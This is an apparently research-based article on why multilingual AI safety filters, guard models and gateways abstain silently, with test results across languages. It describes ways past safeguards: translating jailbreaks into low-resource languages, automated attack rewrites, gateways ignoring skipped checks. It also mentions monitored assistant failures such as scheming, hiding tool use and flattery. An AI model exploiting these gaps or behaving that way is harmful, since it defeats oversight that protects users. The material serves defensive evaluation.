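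Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity and similar attributes, returns an error instead of a score when a program requests an attribute that isn't available in the comment's language. The program can therefore distinguish an unscored comment from one with a low score, but if it ignores the error and continues, it will publish the comment unchecked. Scores can also be inaccurate in languages that Perspective supports. For example, it has given inflated toxicity scores to German text.

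Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and offers no direct help with migration. Customers who move to any of the four services in the first table will lose the error Perspective returns for unsupported languages and will have to build their own check.

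### Why one match is usually enough

Google sets the overall result to MATCH_FOUND if any filter finds a match. Amazon's examples work the same way. A single denied topic, "Fiduciary Advice", is enough to block a user's question about how to invest for retirement. Microsoft's customers set a severity threshold for each category. OpenAI returns an overall flag and category scores, and advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

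When one filter silently returns zero, a guardrail that blocks on any match loses fewer detections than one that blocks on a weighted sum. Suppose an operator uses Amazon's content filters and its denied-topics filter on Amharic text. Of 100 harmful messages, 30 fall under the operator's denied topics, and that filter recognises 80% of them. If the content filters return nothing, the guardrail still blocks 24 messages, because one match is enough. Now suppose the operator scored each of the two filters from 0 to 1, weighted each at 0.5, and blocked at a total of 0.7. With the content filters at zero, the total could not exceed 0.5, so the guardrail would block none of the messages.

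But 24 out of 100 is a poor result. The filters in a commercial service mostly look for different harms, so the filters for credit card numbers and malicious links won't catch hate speech in a message that the hate filter can't process. The filters may also share gaps, since every filter in Amazon's Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish.

Customers can also combine scores from these services into weighted sums. They can do this with OpenAI's category scores, although the company warns that policies based on them may need recalibration when it updates the model. According to the Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod, Amazon's newer interface, InvokeGuardrailChecks, returns separate scores from 0.0 to 1.0 for content filters, prompt attacks and sensitive information. A developer who averages these scores faces all the problems of a fixed weighted combination, even though Amazon's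 standard interface avoids them.

### How integrations lose the status

Many applications call these services through a gateway, a program between the application and the language model. The gateway sends text to a moderation service and then allows or blocks it. It can discard the status when it reduces a detailed reply to one of those two outcomes.

If Model Armor skips its prompt-injection filter because of a server error and the other filters find nothing, the reply contains NO_MATCH_FOUND, PARTIAL and, for the prompt-injection filter, EXECUTION_SKIPPED. A gateway that reads only NO_MATCH_FOUND lets the prompt through as if every filter had run, so the abstention is silent even though the service reported it.

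TrueFoundry's gateway, as documented, blocks content if the overall match state is MATCH_FOUND or any individual filter reports a match. The documented logic doesn't mention the execution state or invocation result. Bifrost, another gateway, passes content unchanged when the result is NO_MATCH_FOUND, according to its documentation, *Google Model Armor*. Bifrost treats FAILURE as a failed call, which is better, but its list of outcomes omits PARTIAL. It logs the invocation result, so an operator could find the incomplete checks afterwards.

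*Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide for the AI testing tool Promptfoo, recommends treating partial, failed and skipped results as "indeterminate rather than clean". It also notes that when Model Armor is unavailable, Google's Vertex AI platform can skip it and continue. An ordinary answer from the language model therefore does not prove that any screening took place.

Google Cloud's *TemplateMetadata* defines an optional setting that tells the system to ignore partial failures of its detectors. The sample command in Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* includes this setting, so a developer who copies the command and fills in the blanks will turn it on, perhaps without noticing.

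Until version 3.14, the Kong gateway's plugin for Google's Model Armor silently ignored results from filter types it didn't know. If Google had added a new filter, the plugin could have ignored that filter's findings. It now blocks such requests, and Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* advises customers to use only filter types that the plugin supports. LiteLLM, another gateway, blocks documents by default if it can't submit them for scanning, but customers can change this setting.

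Other developers choose the opposite default. Mend's *Error handling* describes guardrail software in which a crashed check doesn't stop the request. The result records that execution failed, but the field for policy violations is false, so a program that reads only that field will treat the content as clean. A practical argument for this default is that if a moderation service is down for ten minutes, a gateway that blocks everything it can't check will take the whole application down too. Retrying before blocking would make the stricter policy less disruptive, since a temporary failure may disappear on a second attempt, but it doesn't help with an unsupported language.

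Reading every status field doesn't solve the problem either. Bifrost doesn't pass on Model Armor's per-request language setting, so a Thai prompt reaches the filters without multi-language detection unless the customer has enabled it elsewhere. If all the filters run and find nothing, the reply contains NO_MATCH_FOUND and SUCCESS, and even a gateway that follows Promptfoo's advice will let the prompt through.

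## What tests of guards across languages show

A filter that accepts Amharic text without documented support for the language may lose a lot of recall or none, depending on how its layers handle the text. The worked example with Thai inputs assumed a score of zero. Tests of guards in several languages have found scores that are too low, scores that are too high, and some guards whose verdicts barely change between languages.

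### Translating only the user's request

Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran the most carefully controlled of these tests. The guards they studied use the user's request and a record of what an AI agent has done so far to check each action the agent proposes before it is carried out. The test set had 1,220 proposed actions, 352 of them unsafe, from simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the user's request into five languages and left everything else in English. They also made a version with trivial spacing changes to measure how often a guard changes its verdict for no good reason.

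The table shows results for eight of the 19 guards, with changes in percentage points from English.

| Guard | English recall | Change, German | Change, Amharic | English false positives | Change, German | Change, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0% | −3.1 | −7.4 | 17.2% | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| Safiron 8B | 41.2% | −0.6 | −3.1 | 18.3% | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 91.8% | −0.9 | +1.7 | 43.8% | −7.6 | −3.8 |
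| Gemma 4 12B | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.3% | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7% | 0.0 | +1.7 | 33.8% | +4.7 | +5.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.0% | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | −0.2 | not run | 7.2% | −0.1 | not run |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Translation caused a statistically significant loss of recall only in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B lost the most, but it missed nearly half of the attacks even in English, so an operator would already have had good reason not to rely on it. Several larger open guards instead blocked more harmless steps after translation. ShieldAgent, one of four guards built for agents, became more accurate because it blocked fewer harmless steps in all five languages.

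Guards changed more of their verdicts in rarer languages. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, French changed 1.5 percentage points more of the verdicts than spacing alone did, and Amharic changed 4.4 points more. Rewording the requests in English changed at most 1.4 points of any general-purpose guard's verdicts.

These averages include very large changes on individual requests. A guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of the 26 steps that followed from a request for a Paris hotel recommendation, but 92% when the request was in Turkish. Translating another request into Swahili reduced the share of steps it blocked from 92% to 33%. The test set contains only 58 different requests, so a few of them can change a guard's overall result, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow.

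The results for the strongest models offer limited reassurance. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on all 3,660 paired runs when the researchers removed the user's request. It was deciding from the English record and the proposed action, so the test can't show how well it reads Amharic. Claude Sonnet 5 had no significant change in German, French or Turkish, but the researchers didn't test it in Swahili or Amharic. A filter for chat messages has a harder task than any of these guards because the whole message may be in the unfamiliar language.

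### A judge that allowed more Swahili requests

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, tested a judge on requests entirely in another language. Their system answered questions from 100 English documents, each containing an invented personal detail such as a name, an address or a phone number. They wrote three English requests for each detail and translated them into four other languages, for 300 requests per language. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model instructed in English to block or allow each request.

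| Language of the request | Blocked, English instructions | Blocked after translation back into English | Blocked, instructions in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
| Chinese | 97.7% | 99.0% | 100% |
| German | 96.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Arabic | 96.3% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| Swahili | 76.7% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

Translating the Swahili requests back into English made the result slightly worse, though it should have helped if the problem was that the judge reads Swahili poorly. Li and colleagues suspect that the requests had already lost some of the words that made them look like attempts to extract personal data when the same Qwen model translated them into Swahili. Translating them back couldn't restore those words. The model did shorten many Swahili requests to fragments of under 30 characters, but it also did this to many German ones, and the judge still blocked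 96% of the German requests.

A different judge, Mistral-7B, blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 requests with the same English instructions, so it must have blocked at least 298 of the 300 in Swahili. Either the Swahili requests still contained enough for a judge to recognise, or Mistral blocks nearly everything. The team tested no harmless requests, so it is unclear which explanation is right. The 76.7% therefore describes only one judge working on one model's translations. Translating first with a weak translator lowered the share of attacks blocked in both Arabic and Swahili, and designs like *Sentra-Guard*, which translate before screening, could have the same problem. A dedicated translation program might do better, but Li and colleagues could not obtain the one they wanted.

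The system had a second layer, a set of patterns that matched email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers in the answers. It worked equally well in all five languages, since an email address looks the same in a Swahili answer as in an English one. The system leaked none of these details from the 60 documents that contained them. Names and physical addresses have no fixed form, so for the other 40 documents the system depended mainly on the judge.

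| Language of the request | Documents leaked without the judge (of 40) | Documents leaked with the judge (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35 | 0 |
| German | 31 | 0 |
| Arabic | 30 | 3 |
| Chinese | 25 | 0 |
| Swahili | 17 | 7 |

Adding the judge changed Swahili from the least effective language for an attacker to the most effective. The judge prevented 10 of the 17 Swahili leaks, or 59%. This is lower than its block rate of 76.7% because an attacker who tries three wordings needs only one to work.

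Li and colleagues also tried a multilingual list of words typical of requests for personal data. For 12 of the 25 documents that leaked in Chinese, the list let through at least one of the requests that caused the leak, while the Qwen judge let through none. In Swahili, the list failed on 8 of the 17 documents and the judge on 7. How a rule layer compares with a judge can thus depend on the language.

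### When unfamiliar text scores too high

Inflated scores occur even in widely spoken languages, as when Perspective API rated German text as more toxic than it was. A guard can also learn to treat a foreign script as a sign of danger. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this happening during development of an open guard for user prompts. In preliminary tests, harmful prompts got past the guard far more often in translation than in English. An early design added translations of the harmful training examples but left the harmless ones in English. The resulting guard rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe, because nearly all the Chinese text in its training data was harmful.

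The direction of the error therefore depended on the mix of training examples, so a designer can't predict it from the language alone. For the release, the developers translated matching harmful and harmless prompts into 46 languages. The next table shows the remaining errors for the two released models, which have 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Language group | False positives, 0.8B | Harmful prompts missed, 0.8B | False positives, 4B | Harmful prompts missed, 4B |
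|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| European and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

Compared with the English row of the same table, the smaller guard's false-positive rate stands out only in the Indic and Southeast Asian groups. The report's discussion concludes that this guard over-blocks in every language group other than English, but it uses an English false-positive rate of 4.3% from a different set of benchmarks. The discussion also describes the guard's miss rates in other languages as below the English rate, whereas in the table they are above it in every group. In Southeast Asian languages, the guard flags most of the harmless prompts and still misses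 more harmful ones than in any other group.

The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in these two groups, but their data don't fit that explanation well. Harmful examples made up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where the guard did about as well as in English.

The tools used to build the training data also made errors, both accepting bad examples and rejecting good ones. A translation model refused a request and wrote its refusal in Swahili. A rule-based detector that looked for English refusal phrases found none and silently abstained, so the refusal entered the data as a harmless prompt. The developers replaced the detector with one that compares meanings across languages. A language model that checked whether translations had kept the harmful request rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations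 that a manual review found accurate. The developers turned this check off for Amharic and some other African languages.

### What training on local text gains

*TWGuard* describes a version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 trained further on 16,267 prompts from Taiwan. On 665 other Taiwanese prompts, recall rose from 56.4% to 94.0%, while the false-positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. A version trained on only 1,078 prompts had a recall of 97.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.7%.

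About 69% of the harmful prompts that the original guard missed were phrased as mock-innocent questions, a style common on Taiwanese forums. Others used words from Taiwanese Hokkien, a separate language, written in Chinese characters. A language detector would probably label most of these prompts as Chinese, so a filter that abstains only on languages missing from a vendor's list could still treat them as familiar.

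The way the developers labelled their data may have made the reported recall too high. They used scores from Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service to choose which prompts people would read, and took the harmless examples in the final dataset from prompts with low scores. If both services gave a harmful Taiwanese prompt a low score, it could have entered the dataset as "safe", and a guard that missed it would get credit for a correct answer. The comparison between the two guards is less affected because both were tested against the same labels.

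Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *IndicGuard*, trained a 4-billion-parameter guard on English and ten Indic languages. They report F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are harmful. F1 on user prompts was 0.891 in English and averaged 0.879 across the ten Indic languages. It ranged from 0.75 in Konkani to 0.84 in Nepali across six related languages left out of training. Training on some Indic languages evidently helps with their relatives, though less than training on the language itself. The team made the dataset with Google Translate, so these scores may not carry over to text that people write themselves.

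The claim that the guard never blocks harmless prompts is much weaker. Bramhecha and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0% on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with harmful ones for contrast. They also report an overall accuracy of 58.67% and a refusal rate of 58.44%. These three percentages match a run in which 449 of 450 prompts counted as harmful and one as harmless. In that case, the 0% would be based on a single prompt.

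Training data may never exist for every language, so Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to choose training languages that would help a guard handle many others. They grouped 100 languages into eight clusters by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them, then trained a small guard on 13 languages that together covered all the clusters. They describe the guard as supporting 100 languages, but the main evaluation covered only those 13 and 11 others. For most of the 100, support is expected because of their similarity to the training languages.

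### Unfamiliar rules in a familiar language

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew safety rules from 17 regulatory documents on AI and used them to generate test prompts in 13 language settings, including English, without translation. Some prompts are direct and break a rule openly, while others are disguised, making the same request in the style of, say, a policy review or technical report.

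| Guard | Recall, direct prompts | Recall, disguised prompts | False positives, direct prompts | False positives, disguised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 44% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 22% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, given the rule | 94% | 72% | 27% | 0% |
| BabelGuard 1.5B | 83% | 57% | 13% | 5% |
| BabelGuard 7B, given the rule | 99% | 97% | 6% | 19% |

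OpenAI's service flagged almost nothing in this test, probably because many of the rules fall outside the 13 categories of harm that it scores. It had no way to report that a rule was outside those categories, so it returned the prompts unflagged. It can handle other languages to some extent, since its average F1 was 0.57 on six other multilingual benchmarks. An unfamiliar rule can produce silent abstention in any language, including English.

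The two guards that received the text of the relevant rule did best, which supports using a judge for policies that a classifier has never learned. The BabelGuard models had a further advantage because Zhao and colleagues trained them on examples made the same way as the test prompts. On the six other benchmarks, the BabelGuard models had average F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82, only slightly above PolyGuard-Qwen's 0.77.

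### A model's own refusals

Even if a filter misses a harmful request, the main model may refuse it. Many studies of language and AI safety measure the main model's refusals, so their results don't show how well external filters work. Demirkiran and Ernstberger cite a 2023 study by Yong, Menghini and Bach, in which translating harmful prompts into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards.

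More recent results are mixed. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,235 harmful tasks related to national security and public safety in English and Korean. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several developed in Korea. Across the models, Korean prompts drew less harmful content than English ones. When the researchers asked directly, without jailbreak tactics, the difference was small for closed models and reversed for open ones. Part of the apparent safety in Korean may therefore be only because jailbreaks written in English work less well after translation.

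Korean also has plenty of training data, so the results are weak evidence about Swahili or Amharic. Lee and colleagues discuss another recent study in which English prompts drew more harmful answers from some models than prompts in rarer languages did. That study attributes part of the difference to weaker models being less capable in those languages. If a model's answer contains less harmful detail because the model writes poor Swahili, that isn't evidence that the safeguards work. An operator who tests a whole chatbot in Korean and sees it refuse every harmful request still doesn't know whether the filter in front of it works.

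### The scores behind the verdicts

Most of these tests record a guard's verdict, but a weighted combination uses its score. If translation lowers the score of a harmful prompt from 0.9 to 0.55, a test with a threshold of 0.5 counts the prompt as caught in both languages. In a weighted sum, that layer now contributes over a third less, and the prompt may no longer be blocked.

The agent-guard study has some evidence that this happens, though not for every guard. Most of its guards gave each step a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the main results count 0.5 or more as a block. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also counted how many verdicts changed under translation when only a score of 1 counted as a block. With this stricter threshold, the share that changed, beyond the effect of spacing, rose from 2.2 to 5.7 percentage points for Nemotron 3.5 30B but fell from 1.8 to 0.7 for Nemotron Nano 9B. A guard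 whose recall stays at 100% in every language may therefore still be returning different scores.

A wrong "safe" verdict could come from a score of 0.03 or 0.45. GuardChain, the cascade that escalates anything from 0.35 to 0.65, would allow the prompt that scored 0.03 and pass the one that scored 0.45 to a stronger layer. Hardly any of these studies publish the scores of the prompts that guards missed. *TWGuard* comes closest, by measuring precision and recall across all thresholds. The area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.65 for the original guard and 0.97 after local training. Lowering the original guard's threshold would have caught more of the missed prompts, but it would also have produced many more false positives.

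The tests also require an answer for every input. None of the guards could report that it was unable to read a prompt. IndicGuard's evaluation comes closest to allowing for this, because it records a malformed answer as an error and never as "safe".

Only Li and colleagues tested two layers together, and their system blocked a leak if either layer caught it. None of the studies put translated prompts through a weighted sum with fixed weights or measured how often several guards miss the same translated prompt. Some of the data needed to check which guards fail together already exist for AI agents, because Demirkiran and Ernstberger have published 489,000 verdicts from their 19 guards, all on the same 1,220 steps.

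## Whether uncertainty signals and extra layers recover missed cases

If a guard has no way to abstain, another part of the filter has to detect unfamiliar text. A filter could use the guard's own confidence, compare the text with the guard's training data, have a second model check the verdict, or run more guards. Researchers have tested all four methods, though mostly on English text.

### The guard's own confidence

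The guard's score is the easiest signal to use because the filter already has it, but as with GuardChain, it doesn't help when the guard is confidently wrong. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured how confident three released prompt-injection detectors were about the attacks they missed. For each detector, Biswas chose a threshold that gave about 1% false positives on a familiar collection, then kept it fixed while changing the type of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, but the average confidence in the wrong verdicts was always between 0.99 and 1.00. Sending low-confidence verdicts to review would have caught few of the missed attacks.

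Part of this result may come from the set-up. If harmless prompts score close to zero, the threshold is also close to zero, and every missed attack must score below it. Either way, the missed attacks scored in the same range as harmless text.

Guards that classify better don't necessarily have more reliable confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares guards by how often they are wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the best at classification but made substantially more of these errors than LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces.

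Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of possible labels, and a filter could treat a set containing both "harmful" and "safe" as an abstention. *Conf-Guard* (2026) explains that the set is guaranteed to contain the right label with a chosen probability only if new inputs are exchangeable with the calibration examples, which roughly means that they come from the same source. A Thai prompt doesn't meet that condition if the operator calibrated the filter on English.

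### Comparing the text with the training data

An unfamiliarity detector measures how much an input differs from the training data, whatever score the guard gives it. Testing one is difficult because companies train their guards on so much safety data that outsiders can't easily find inputs unfamiliar to the guards. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guards on 85,164 labelled conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure by AI assistants. Those failures included answering jailbreaks, hiding tool use, writing insecure code and flattering users. Their benchmark, MOOD, measures each method's recall on the excluded failures when its threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

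The team tested two main unfamiliarity detectors. The first uses perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on the safe conversations predicts the text poorly. The second uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the guard's internal activations lie from those for safe training conversations, adjusted for how much those normally vary. The team added the detector's score to the guard's score, giving it the largest weight that didn't reduce recall on familiar harmful conversations.

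The table shows results for guards built on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of safe conversations translated into Swahili that each method flagged.

| Method | Recall, familiar failures | Recall, jailbreaks | Recall, insecure code | Average recall, seven unfamiliar sets | False positives, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 90.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
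| Five guards, highest score | 90.3% | 48.4% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 91.1% | 61.1% | 0.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 64.7% | 1.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both detectors | 91.1% | 70.0% | 0.6% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The published averages are higher, at 38.8% for one guard and 45.7% for the guard with both detectors, because they include the familiar failures.

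Using five guards instead of one didn't help because their scores rose and fell together. Adding both detectors raised average recall by about eight percentage points, but the combination still missed six in ten unfamiliar failures, including nearly all the insecure code and deceptive tool use. In the tool-use conversations, only a few words were unusual, so those words barely affected the perplexity of the whole text.

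The gain also varied between models. For a Qwen guard with 1.5 billion parameters, the two detectors raised the published average from 29.3% to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a Qwen guard 20 times its size. For the largest Gemma guard, they raised it only from 40.4% to 40.8%. With the 9B guard and a stricter false-positive rate of 0.5%, adding one or both detectors gained only one or two percentage points.

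More varied training data helped with some failures. When the team trained the 9B guard on six of the excluded sets and tested it on the seventh, recall on scheming rose from 37% to 82%, but recall on insecure code rose only from 0% to 2%.

### What the Swahili test measured

Used alone, the guard flagged none of the 500 harmless Swahili conversations, apparently the best result, but a guard that gave all Swahili text a low score would have done the same. The test included no harmful Swahili, so it doesn't show whether the guard could assess the conversations or was silently abstaining.

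The Mahalanobis detector, by contrast, flagged nearly all the Swahili text as unfamiliar. It would therefore probably have flagged harmful Swahili too, even if the guard had rated it safe with high confidence. But the combined score counts unfamiliarity as evidence of harm, so a service that used it would block almost everyone who wrote in Swahili. A filter could instead treat the detector's flag as an explicit abstention, ignore the guard's score and pass the text to a judge that handles Swahili. Feng and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

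Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false positive rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while recall on the main test sets didn't change. But those recall figures don't include harmful Swahili. The 20 examples make Swahili count as familiar without improving the guard's ability to classify it. If the guard gives harmful Swahili low scores, this fix brings back the silent abstention that the detector had exposed. *HaloGuard 1.0* had to add harmless examples in each language, but here the guard would need harmful ones as well.

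The Mahalanobis distance detector should add little delay because it uses activations the guard has already computed, whereas the perplexity detector requires running a second language model on the whole conversation.

### A second model that checks the verdict

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained or prompted a second model to estimate whether a guard's verdict was right. This model receives the text and the verdict but not the guard's score, so its input is the same whether the guard missed a case confidently or hesitantly. They tested it on 13 collections of harmful prompts, attacks and harmless requests, holding out one collection at a time and using only the other twelve for training or for examples in the prompt.

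The best results came from prompting GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples. The table shows the most accurate version for each guard.

| Guard | Guard's accuracy | Second model's accuracy | Wrong verdicts identified | Collections where accuracy improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 84% | 72% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 61% | 6 of 13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 69% | 83% | 62% | 9 of 13 |

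A model that marks a yes-or-no verdict as wrong has in effect given the opposite verdict, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better classifier than the guards. Running such a large model on every input would also give up the speed that makes small guards useful. A smaller version, a network that uses an embedding of the text, raised accuracy by 14 percentage points for Granite Guardian but by only 1 point for gpt-oss-safeguard.

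To study abstention, the team used smaller models that output a probability that the verdict is right. They ranked the verdicts by this probability, accepted those at the top and withheld the rest. This is how many verdicts the best ranking could accept for each limit on errors:

| Errors among accepted verdicts | Verdicts accepted |
|---|---|
| No limit (33% to 44%, depending on the guard) | 100% |
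| At most 15% | 37.5% to 52% |
| At most 10% | 24% to 36% |

An operator who wanted an error rate of at most 10% would have to send 64% to 76% of inputs to another layer or a reviewer. The test sets contain many attacks, so ordinary traffic would probably need less review.

The operator would also have trouble choosing the cut-off. On unseen collections, the estimated probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by an average of at least 20 percentage points, so an estimated probability of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of such verdicts are right. The ranking was more reliable than the probabilities, but an operator still needs labelled examples from the new kind of traffic to choose a cut-off. Faulkner and colleagues report no results by language. If the second model also performs poorly on Amharic, it may approve the guard's wrong verdicts.

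### Whether more layers catch different attacks

The usual argument for adding layers is that one may catch what another misses. If two layers each miss 20% of attacks independently, only 4% get past both. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this idea with seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open language model. An automated attack kept rewriting 100 harmful requests to get past each safeguard, and the researchers repeated the process three times.

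| Safeguards in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Guard model only | 3% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt only | 65% |
| Any one of the other five | 72% to 75% |
| Six together, without the guard model | 57% |
| All seven together | 2% |

The guard model provided nearly all of the protection. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time against the guard alone and 2% against the full stack, a difference too small to show that the other six components added anything. A different type of attack, which used far less computing power, got past the guard 19% of the time, so the guard's result depends on the attacker.

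One of the weak safeguards, a filter for improbable text similar to MOOD's perplexity detector, blocked every prompt that ended in a string of odd characters but none of the 100 fluent rewrites. On 800 prompts that the researchers ran through every safeguard, this filter and one other blocked nothing, and two more blocked 7 and 30. A quorum rule like the one Singh and colleagues tested on image detectors would still count all four as having returned a result.

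The safeguards didn't fail independently. Failures of any two safeguards other than the guard model had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.65. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. The researchers therefore couldn't attribute the shared failures to similarities between the safeguards.

Measuring each layer separately also gave too optimistic a picture of the whole. The separate results for the six weaker safeguards implied that 47% of attacks would succeed, but 57% did. The full stack also refused more harmless prompts than expected. It refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. The unprotected model refused only 8. The stack also refused 398 of 400 other harmless prompts meant to provoke wrongful refusals.

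All of these prompts were in English. If attackers switched to a language the guard couldn't read, the filter would depend on the other six safeguards, and more than half of the attacks got past those even in English.

Silent abstention could also have distorted the study's own grading. The language model that graded the results refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. Alotaibi and Ahmed recorded these refusals separately and gave the responses to a second grader, which judged 167 of them to be successful attacks. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

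### Comparing foreign prompts with English examples

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, did test other languages. Their filter compares each new prompt's multilingual embedding with a "codebook" of 13,811 harmful English prompts and blocks the prompt if it is similar enough to any entry. They used two translation programs to translate test prompts from four collections into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The table gives recall at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

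| Test collection | English | Russian, Chinese and Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the codebook's source | 25.6% | 20.1% to 22.8% |
| Templated prompt injections | 91.9% | 78.5% to 87.7% |
| JailbreakBench, varied harmful requests | 23.0% | 14.0% to 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, varied unsafe content | 3.3% | 4.5% to 6.4% |

The type of content affected detection much more than the language did. The filter caught most translated attacks that followed a common template, but almost none of the attacks in the most varied collection, even in English. A prompt that resembles no known attack gets a low score whether it is harmless or a new kind of attack, so silent abstention is built into this design. The Mahalanobis detector instead measures distance from safe text, so it tends to give anything unusual a high score.

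The recall figures in the table use a separate threshold for each language, which matters because translation lowered the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts. In other results from the paper, which appear to use a single threshold for all languages, recall on the first collection fell from 98% in English to 70% in one set of Arabic translations, while the false-positive rate fell from 80% to 29%. A filter that blocks 80% of harmless English prompts is useless in practice, but the comparison still shows the shift. Getting close to 1% false positives required a threshold of 0.79 in English and 0.73 in Arabic.

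The paper also reports that the filter cut successful jailbreaks on the first collection by 96% on average. At a 1% false positive rate, the filter caught only about a quarter of the harmful prompts in that collection, so the 96% reduction probably came from a much looser threshold.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports a similar shift inside three language models. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of training data but only 43.9% in languages with little. A harmfulness score based on the models' internal activations still separated harmful from harmless requests in the languages with little data, but the scores were lower overall. The researchers adjusted the threshold for each language using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples.

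This study covered the main model's refusals, not guards, but if a guard's scores shift in the same way, a few dozen labelled prompts per language could recover some of the lost recall without retraining. If the guard's score is part of a weighted sum, the operator would have to correct the score itself before weighting it. Neither correction helps if the score no longer ranks harmful text above harmless text, which was nearly the case for the codebook on Aegis 2.0.

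### The cost of sending uncertain cases to review

When a filter marks a case as uncertain, someone usually has to review it. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) measured how much review an unfamiliar language creates. They trained a multilingual model on English examples to detect hate speech, then tested it on 3,017 posts in English, in a mixture of Tamil and English, and in Tamil. The filter allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to review.

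| Outcome | English | Tamil–English mixture | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| All posts sent to review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |

The signal worked here. Most Tamil posts received middling scores, and fewer hateful posts got through than in English, but reviewers would have had to read almost two thirds of the Tamil posts. The very low cut-off for allowing a post contributed to both results. GuardChain's default cut-off of 0.35 would have left reviewers with less to read, but might have let more hateful posts through.

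The result also depends on the model. A different hate-speech detector flagged 43.6% of harmless posts in the mixed language, compared with 2.9% in English.

The team tried two other rules for choosing which posts to review. One, based on the model's confidence, raised the review rate for Tamil to 78.6%. The other sent a Tamil post to review if the decision on it differed from the decision on its English version. This rule let through only 0.5% of hateful posts, with a review rate of 67.5%. But the team already had the English originals, and a real service would have to translate each post first. Li and colleagues found that translating requests back into English with a weak translator could make a judge miss more of them.

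Suppose a service receives 10,000 posts, 500 of them in Tamil and the rest in English. At these rates, Tamil posts make up 5% of the total but about 20% of the review queue. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues warn that the extra delay and scrutiny could fall on communities that often mix languages.

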